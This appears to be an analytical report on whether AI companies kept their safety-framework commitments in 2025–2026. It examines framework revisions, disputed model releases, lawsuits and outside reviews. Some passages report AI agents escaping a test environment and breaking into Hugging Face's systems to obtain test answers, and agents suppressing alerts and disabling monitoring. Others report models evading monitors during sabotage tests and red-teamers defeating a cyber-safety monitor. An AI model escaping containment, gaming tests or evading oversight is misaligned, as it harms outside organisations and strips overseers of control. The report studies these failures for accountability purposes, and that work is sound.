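| Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Eight days before it released the first model that needed ASL-3 | Few employees could steal a model, and a way around the safeguards is the likelier route to misuse | None |
| Anthropic ends its pause commitment, February 2026 | Before any release was known to require a pause, but with one research threshold getting hard to rule out | A long public explanation | Risk Reports, a Roadmap, and delays that depend on competitors |
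| xAI drops its commitment to outside testing of safeguards, August 2025 | A month after it released Grok 4 | No clear one, according to Stelling and colleagues | Optional access to unredacted documents |

The xAI change looks most like simple weakening. Letting testers read a document is not a substitute for letting them attack the safeguards, and the company gave no clear reason for the change. The change is less serious because the old text was only a draft, but it is still not an improvement.

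The change on insiders also looks more like weakening than learning. Anthropic's reason has some merit, since a trick that defeats the safeguards could give many users access to dangerous help at once. But a single employee could also steal a model and put it online, where everyone could use it without safeguards, so the harm could be large even if few people are able to steal it. The strongest point in Anthropic's favour is Karnofsky's statement that staff had disagreed about whether ASL-3 was ever meant to stop sophisticated insiders, so the new footnote may have settled an ambiguity. However, he also thought that stopping skilled employees with authorised access was unrealistic in the time available, which suggests that Anthropic would have failed to meet the stricter reading.

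Anthropic dropped its pause commitment after learning that its thresholds were hard to measure and that it was unwilling to stop alone. It told the public before a release forced it to decide whether to pause, but the change still weakened its framework. The old commitment was supposed to stop the company from releasing a dangerous model, whereas a Risk Report, one of the replacements, can inform people of the danger. According to Thomas, Anthropic's staff could read early discussion of a policy like version 3 in January 2025, so for about a year the company kept publishing a commitment that it was considering dropping.

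Timing alone can mislead because developers release models so often. If a company releases six models a year at even intervals, about 23 percent of days fall within the two weeks before a release, so an innocent revision will often look suspicious. Whether the release would have violated the old framework matters more, but outsiders often lack the information to tell. To judge the insider footnote, for example, they would need to know how well Anthropic could have stopped its own engineers in May 2025.

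## Model releases checked against promises

The wording of a safety framework matters only if the company follows it when a valuable model is ready for release. Outsiders can check this by comparing a promise with what the company did for a model it covered. The most systematic check covers promises that companies made to the White House in 2023, mostly before safety frameworks existed. The public evidence on the frameworks themselves consists mainly of disputes over particular models.

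### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Some of the commitments resemble those in safety frameworks, such as testing whether models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Others cover more everyday concerns, such as labelling AI-generated images.

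Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using excerpts from the original text. The questions included whether a company had outside experts attack its models to find dangers, and whether it had a programme to detect employees who might steal a model. Two researchers independently answered every question for each company, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. They used only material from the companies themselves, not press reports or leaks.

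OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta both scored 67. The other ten companies scored 53 or less, and Apple came last with 13. The average was 53 percent, but results differed greatly between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
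| Research the risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about dangers with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find dangers | 35% |
| Apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect models from theft | 17% or 23% |

The two figures in the last row seem to differ because of one company, Palantir. In their text, Wang and colleagues list it among the companies with no marks for protecting models, but they give it full marks in their results table. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies had published nothing that earned marks in this category.

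A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and some of the sixteen companies build few models of their own, so they had little that could be stolen. Wang and colleagues accept that companies can have good reason to keep some security measures secret, but they point out that at least one company earned the mark on each question about theft, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

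High scores can mislead too. Half the companies got full marks for labelling because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something that worked against it. Meta got the mark for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. Every company reported what its models could do, but these reports also advertise the models, and the study can't show how much the companies would have done without the commitments.

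The two researchers at first gave the same answer on 76 percent of the questions about whether a company had shown that it kept its commitments. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements partly to vague wording in the commitments. Safety frameworks are usually more specific, but people still disagree about whether developers have followed them.

### xAI's limit on lying

At the 2024 Seoul summit, xAI, which makes the Grok models, promised to write a safety framework. It published a draft in February 2025 and a more complete version that August, six months after its own deadline, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies and publishes what it considers violations.

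The August version set a limit on dishonesty as measured by MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict what it appears to believe when it has a reason to lie. By Gallagher's account, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on this test. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

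This is the strongest public case against a developer, because the limit and the score are both numbers and they conflict. xAI's defence depends on an exception for coding models. Such an exception has some merit, since programmers rarely ask a coding tool the kind of question that MASK contains. Gallagher objects that coding models often act on their own, which raises the risk of their escaping human control. xAI had also finished the framework only a week earlier and could have written the exception into it.

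xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, which seems to be a slip for dishonesty.) The company may have made the model more honest in order to meet its promise, which would mean the promise worked. It may instead have trained the model to do well on this particular test. Auditors in Gujarat reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit, but one score just below a limit is too little to support the same suspicion.

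### Google's updated model

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When Midas asked again, the spokesperson said Google had also run further safety tests, which supported the decision to release Deep Think. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that the public had used it for seven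 days without being able to see its evaluations.

The inference is plausible, but the release date does not prove which model Google was running a week earlier. The jump in the score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Deep Think spends longer on each problem than the ordinary model. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer. The passage Gallagher quotes from the framework commits Google to evaluating a model but does not mention publishing the results. If the further tests covered the dangers in the framework and Google finished them before the launch, it kept this promise, even though it withheld the results. Google could settle the matter by publishing the results and the dates of the tests.

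Google had faced a similar complaint the year before. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. The White House commitments included public reporting but set no deadline for it, so critics could call the card late but couldn't show that Google had broken a commitment.

### OpenAI's "ambiguous" safeguard

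GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released on February 5, 2026, was the first the company treated as High in cyber ability. For models with a High rating, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires, among other things, safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, if the company uses the model on a large scale internally. Without these safeguards, a model that is good at hacking might get around the company's controls.

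OpenAI did not claim to have met this standard. It wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore California's new law, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

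The framework lists risks and required safeguards in separate columns. OpenAI cites the phrase "in conjunction with" as evidence that the safeguards are required only when a model has both High cyber ability and autonomy, but that phrase comes from the description of the risk. The list of safeguards does not mention autonomy, so on a literal reading High cyber ability is enough to require them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said of the wording that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

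But OpenAI's reading has some support. The only risk in that entry that clearly calls for misalignment safeguards is the one that involves both abilities. A forum post about the 2025 rewrite, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had also found the requirement confusing before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Its author thought that High cyber ability would "probably" trigger the safeguards, but that long-range autonomy might be the crucial ability. The author also called OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety", so a wish to help the company does not explain this reading.

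Even if OpenAI is right about the text, it still had to judge whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and the opinion of its own experts. It treated the model as High in cyber ability because it could not rule this out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence that the model had it. The system card contains a hint of such evidence, since US government testers saw the model still finding new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. The testers did not report a complete attack without human direction, so this falls short of OpenAI's definition, but it gives some reason to doubt the company's conclusion.

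OpenAI was monitoring how its staff used the model, though not in real time. It conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report described in its framework. The two sides therefore agree on most of what OpenAI did but disagree about what it had promised. Gallagher points out that no independent body could decide the question before the release, and California's Attorney General declined to tell Nolan whether there was an investigation. The Midas Project's best argument is that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI could have corrected it before the release instead of announcing its interpretation in the model's own system card.

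The same release shows OpenAI following other parts of the framework even when this meant restricting paying customers. It accepted the High rating without proof that the model met the threshold. Because of that rating, customers who often use the riskier functions must verify their identity, and a monitor can redirect suspicious requests to a weaker model. In a test on difficult examples, only about a quarter of the answers the monitor flagged were in the risky categories. OpenAI had chosen to accept many false alarms in order to catch nearly everything dangerous.

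### The missing risk tiers

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of a different breach in September 2026. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators and published in May, rates dangers in three tiers. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview released in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September did not give a tier for any danger.

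Forlini describes the framework as promising a tier for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and loss of control over a model. But in the text, OpenAI commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It has not defined any for manipulation, and it calls most of those for loss of control "exploratory". It says it reviews the tiers for each danger when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. But its passages on risk assessment don't commit it to publishing the result, so it could have assigned the tiers privately.

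The omission makes little practical difference for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the High and Critical levels in the Preparedness Framework, which the system cards do report, so Astra's Critical cyber rating amounts to tier 3. Loss of control has no such equivalent, so a rating would have been most informative there. A model reaches tier 2 if, among other things, it can reliably avoid detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. To assign a tier, OpenAI would have to decide whether "sometimes" is close enough to "reliably".

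OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it had complied with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. This explains why it reported the older ratings, but not why it gave no rating for loss of control. OpenAI published much of the evidence for such a rating, including a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's work in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model. But it did not say what it concluded from that evidence. If the company assigned the tiers and kept them private, the charge depends on whether it had a duty to publish them. If it never assigned them, the complaint is stronger, though OpenAI could still argue that doing so was not yet practicable.

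### Anthropic's own list of shortfalls

Anthropic found the four shortfalls it reported in October 2024 by reviewing its own compliance. It gave reasons for the two that concerned procedure. Its tests were late because staff were improving the methods, and it had replaced placeholder tests with ones it considered stronger. It thought the old policy could be read as requiring an amendment before such a change.

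The other two shortfalls concern whether the tests could give adequate warning of danger. Some tests left out techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. An attacker would use both, so a test without them may underestimate how dangerous a model is. The safety margin was meant to provide a warning well before a larger model became dangerous, but Anthropic concluded that nobody could yet predict abilities with that much confidence.

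A count of violations would treat these four alike, although a missing technique could hide a danger and a three-day delay probably could not. Anthropic itself judged that all four posed minimal risk. It had recorded the missing techniques in an internal report, and outsiders would have had little chance of finding them if the company had not admitted to them.

Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. The added flexibility, including the longer interval between tests, prevents some breaches only by loosening the rule. Better tracking could reduce real failures, and Anthropic promised to keep a systematic record of gaps in its testing methods.

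### What the warning about Astra cost OpenAI

OpenAI publicly warned about Astra on August 7, 2026, the day after reaching that conclusion. It paused the work that did not yet meet its stricter security rules and began monitoring all uses in which Astra acted on its own. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework.

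Eleven days later, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It said that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, along with a significant amount of other work on Astra, and that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

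It is uncertain how much of this the framework caused. OpenAI had begun tightening its controls after the Hugging Face incident, before the warning about Astra. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, though the incident had made them more urgent. The framework had the most influence on the measures OpenAI announced on August 7, because they applied to Astra and came within a day of the finding.

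OpenAI's duty to halt development of a Critical model lasts only until it has "specified" adequate safeguards, which is easier than putting them in place. OpenAI could argue that it specified the new controls on August 7 and was then free to continue any work that met them. Under this reading a partial halt is enough, but the promise is weaker than the word "halt" suggests. A separate passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but the public has only OpenAI's judgement on whether they do. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, yet on August 18 it still described the update as future work.

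OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the warning, so the delay was short. The response still counts against the theory that firms keep only the promises that are easy to keep, because nobody outside OpenAI could have known what its internal tests showed, and the company could have kept Astra's rating at High with little risk of exposure. OpenAI may have benefited from the announcement, since a Critical rating also advertises a powerful model. The Hugging Face incident had also made OpenAI's security a public issue, which made being caught more damaging. A similar warning at a time when OpenAI's security was getting less public attention would be a better test of the framework.

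### Sorting the cases

The table groups the disputed releases and admitted shortfalls by how the developer's practice differed from its written plan. It leaves out the response to Astra, where OpenAI at least partly did what it had promised.

| What the developer does | Cases | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Does not take a promised step, or takes it late | xAI's late framework; Anthropic's late tests; Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro; OpenAI's missing risk tiers | Firm for xAI and Anthropic; Google had no fixed deadline; OpenAI may not have promised to publish tiers |
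| Takes the step in a way that does not serve its aim | Anthropic's tests without basic techniques | Firm, from Anthropic's own admission |
| Reinterprets the text when a decision is due | xAI's Grok Code Fast 1; OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex; Google's Deep Think | Strong for xAI, divided for OpenAI, weak for Google |
| Changes the text to fit the practice | Anthropic's longer interval between tests | Firm, and Anthropic gave a reason |
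| Writes a thinner document for the regulator | No clear case | With the risk tiers, OpenAI's document for regulators went further than its system cards |

The most publicized disputes are mostly about interpretation. In each, the company argued that a rule did not cover its model because the model was a coding model, lacked autonomy, or was not really new. A company has a motive to argue this way just before a release, when following the rule would mean delay and changing it would attract attention. Some of these arguments may still be correct, because no one can foresee every case when writing a rule. At present, the company selling the model decides how the rules apply in unforeseen cases.

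Most of the cases are also single events, so they do not establish decoupling in the strict sense, which requires a lasting gap. The missing tiers come closest, because OpenAI left them out of three system cards in a row. But that only counts as a gap if OpenAI had promised to assign or publish them.

### Why the public record is biased

Gallagher sees a consistent pattern of companies setting aside safety commitments when they conflict with releasing a model. The Midas Project's list could give this impression even if companies usually kept their word, because the group looks for changes and violations and has nothing to report when a developer runs every promised test on time.

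The number of disputes reveals little about how often developers break their promises, because nobody knows what share of breaches outsiders find. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and each release involves 20 promises that someone could check. That makes 600 chances a year to break a promise. If outsiders found five breaches and missed none, the breach rate would be under 1 percent. If those five were only one in twenty of the actual breaches, there would have been 100, and the rate would be about 17 percent.

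The record is also biased against developers that make precise promises. xAI exposed itself to criticism by setting a numerical limit, whereas OpenAI promised that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" risk. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI paid testers to attack a monitor meant to block dangerous cyber requests. In 1,375 hours, they found six methods that defeated it on every request they tried. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another method in about ten hours. It worked on 78 percent of a set of prohibited requests when testers could try each one up to 200 times. OpenAI decided that the risk was still small enough, because attackers would also face other safeguards and might lose their accounts. That decision may well be right, but because the promise contained no figure, it is hard to imagine a test result that would have proved OpenAI in breach.

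Companies that disclose more give critics more evidence to use against them. OpenAI itself published the admissions that its critics used over GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic's four shortfalls would probably have stayed unknown if it hadn't disclosed them. The study of the White House commitments has the opposite bias, because a company that published nothing scored zero. This helps explain why OpenAI came first in that study and then faced more of these disputes than any other developer. Ranking companies by the number of accusations against them would be a mistake, since a company with vague promises and brief system cards could easily come first.

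## What investigators and outside reviewers have found inside companies

Outsiders could argue about xAI's dishonesty score because the company had published both the limit and the result. They have much less evidence about promised steps that take place inside a company, because only internal records show how the staff on duty responded to an alarm. In 2026, some of this information became public through an attack by OpenAI's own models, a lawsuit, and reviewers whom the companies let in.

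### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. (Agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction.) OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test, so other people's safety depended on the company containing the agents and noticing if they got out.

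OpenAI (2026) first described the incident on July 21. It wrote that its tests run in a "highly isolated environment" and that its own security team had discovered the activity. OpenAI's August 26 technical report contains a much longer history.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training got onto the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this around the same time |
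| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert | Staff traced it to a hacking test, and those on call advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–7 | An internal service failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, fixed weaknesses and resumed hacking tests |
| July 8–13 | Agents got onto the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
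| July 19–20 | A security tool raised another alert | Investigated, recognised the connection and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI's own tools did raise the alert of July 19, so the July statement was not false. But the break-in had ended six days earlier, and Hugging Face had already detected and stopped it. The statement also left out the warnings from May and June. OpenAI called its findings preliminary and had made the connection only the day before, so it may not yet have worked out the full history. Even so, someone who read only that statement would have thought the isolation had failed once, when it had been failing since May.

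OpenAI also has systems that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had used them mainly on its staff's coding work and not on research tests like these. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Outsiders can't check this, and OpenAI made the estimate knowing what to look for. If the estimate is right, OpenAI had a suitable method but wasn't using it on tests that it ran with safeguards switched off.

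OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". On June 27 its staff knew that the agents were exchanging messages in a way nobody had intended. More than a week later, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the messages or understand their importance. Similarly, Boeing's engineers knew things about MCAS that the manager who approved its redesign did not know.

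If OpenAI's account is right, this was closer to means-ends decoupling than to a broken rule. Staff investigated the alerts and fixed the weaknesses they found, but the process did not contain the agents. OpenAI has an interest in this account, though, and its report concentrates on technical lessons. The company says a review of how it responds to such incidents is continuing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report lacked self-reflection, especially about decision-making and safety culture.

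He found a separate inquiry far more revealing. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents had coordinated the attack. But they studied the agents, and the decision that matters most for judging OpenAI's procedures was made by people, who advised letting the test continue after June 27.

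### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring people that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. No court has ruled on these allegations.

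Bonta therefore describes policy-practice decoupling, while OpenAI describes a process that failed. OpenAI's own timeline partly supports him, because the company let a test continue after the June alert and resumed hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. But it fixed the weaknesses it knew about before resuming the tests, which fits poorly with the claim that it simply ignored the danger. The significance of a breach also depends on which policies Bonta means, since a breach of the Preparedness Framework would be direct evidence about safety frameworks, while a breach of an ordinary security rule would show only that OpenAI was careless about computer security.

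Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it acknowledged these incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This allegation is more credible than most of the others because Bonta attributes the number to OpenAI, which could easily show that it had said something else. However, "lost control" may cover anything from a brief unauthorised connection to a serious attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the Hugging Face attack as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models.

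If both numbers are right, the public knew about no more than a third of the incidents. An incident is not the same as a breach of a safety framework, so this fraction can't be used to estimate how many breaches stay hidden. But it shows how much can be missing from the public record, even for a company that publishes a lot.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports on the incident and to stronger safeguards, and said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab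 had identified.

The two sides disagree about how OpenAI found out. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own alert came first, and OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face. Messages between the two companies would show which version is correct.

A complaint is one-sided because plaintiffs choose the facts that help them win. Bonta makes his allegations "based on information and belief", so he need not have proved them yet. The lawsuit could eventually produce better evidence than either side has published, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal records and its staff to testify under oath. If the parties settle early, much of that material may never become public.

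Bonta is relying on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. The Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Bonta has sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, so if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted, for example, each customer OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost it far more.

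### What OpenAI changed, and what failed again

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack on July 25. It then began extending its monitoring to all work in which a model has access to tools. Under its new rules, staff receive severe alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On June 27, the default had been to continue the test unless somebody decided to stop it.

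In September another research model gained limited access to the internet. In response, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the controls that followed. The company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

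The September failure shows that the first round of fixes was not enough. The response was very different from the one in June, when a more serious warning stopped no tests. Boone reports that OpenAI also disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A 30-minute rule gives little protection against this problem because it depends on the alert arriving. Bonta cites the problem in his complaint.

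Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself, so it is better evidence of what the company has decided to do than of what its staff do every day. The same caution applies to Boeing, which had impressive new procedures on paper within a few years of the MAX crashes.

### An incident that Anthropic missed

Anthropic's experience gives some support to Pusateri's point that the problem is not OpenAI's alone, and shows how an honest company can publish an incomplete account. On July 30, 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff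 noticed the omission in August, while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident from January 2026.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. In all four, the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

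Anthropic itself found the fourth incident, because METR was going to look at the records. An outside reviewer can therefore improve a company's account before reading it. The search still depended on one of Anthropic's own models to assess the behavior of other models. A second team could test that model's reliability by rereading a random sample of the transcripts it cleared.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

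*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on METR's website in October, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful aims of their own. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August Risk Report, which contains material that Anthropic left out of the public version, and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence Anthropic gave, but not check that evidence against test records.

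The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its models as of July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training, so the reassurance weakens with each more capable model. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

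Examples that appear only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold them, because describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But without the review, people who read only the public version could not have known that it gave too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

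Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made only minor changes after its comments and kept all their conclusions. Their criticism is more credible because Anthropic could have blocked it. Veto rights still bias the public record as a whole, because outsiders might never learn about a harsh review that a company blocked.

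METR had far more access for a second review in November, including a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research by then. This is a disagreement over uncertain evidence, not proof that Anthropic broke its policy.

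Readers cannot easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers, which is plausible for data on how fast its research is going. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together.

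Other companies also control what reviewers reveal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR also needs Anthropic's permission for any future review, so METR agreeing with the company is somewhat weaker evidence than METR criticizing it.

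Neither review covered whether Anthropic had carried out the steps in its policy. In the 2024 version, Anthropic promised an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. No such review appears to be public. Such a review would be the most direct evidence from any frontier developer on whether practice follows policy.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

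*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that some risks depend on how a developer uses and controls its models internally, so that evaluators need to see its systems, staff and documents. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let in evaluators with the same access as employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. That November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations:

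- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.
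- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI keeps considerable control over the scope. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the chosen training run and the agreed access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, says that Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and that OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals, which gives OpenAI at least some reason not to refuse.

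OpenAI also chose its assessors, as the plants in Gujarat once did, and each person Transluce sends needs OpenAI's approval. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure, but it hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

The rules on publication are more generous than a veto. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain publicly how its work was limited. Two other rules could keep important findings from the public:

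- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A model of that kind drove most of the Hugging Face attack.
- Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told an assessor about a decision like the one on June 27, the public might hear only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

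Both rules have a legitimate purpose. Internal models may contain trade secrets, and employees speak more freely if their remarks will not appear in a report. An unpublished finding may still have some effect, because Transluce's complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and oversees the company's safety work.

The same committee hears Transluce's disputes with OpenAI. Transluce must first raise a disagreement with its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the matter to executives and the committee, or directly to the committee if that fails. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is still part of OpenAI, so nobody outside the organisation can overrule a refusal.

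NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz sees the announcement as a retreat from the September pledge, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. OpenAI calls it a first phase, so it could still keep the promise later.

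*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments of model alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and the security controls on those agents, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's pilots are temporary and mostly concern alignment and monitoring. As announced, none focuses mainly on the containment that failed in July, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework. The assessors could find that a model behaves well without learning whether OpenAI ran every test it had promised.

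### How staff can report a breach

Employees see much more than any visiting assessor, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have given them a way to report a breach of the company's safety policy. Under the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic let staff anonymously notify the executive responsible for the policy, and promised to protect them from retaliation. Reports about that executive could go to board members. Anthropic also promised not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers staff to the company's general policy on raising concerns, and commits the company to investigating possible violations and correcting those it confirms.

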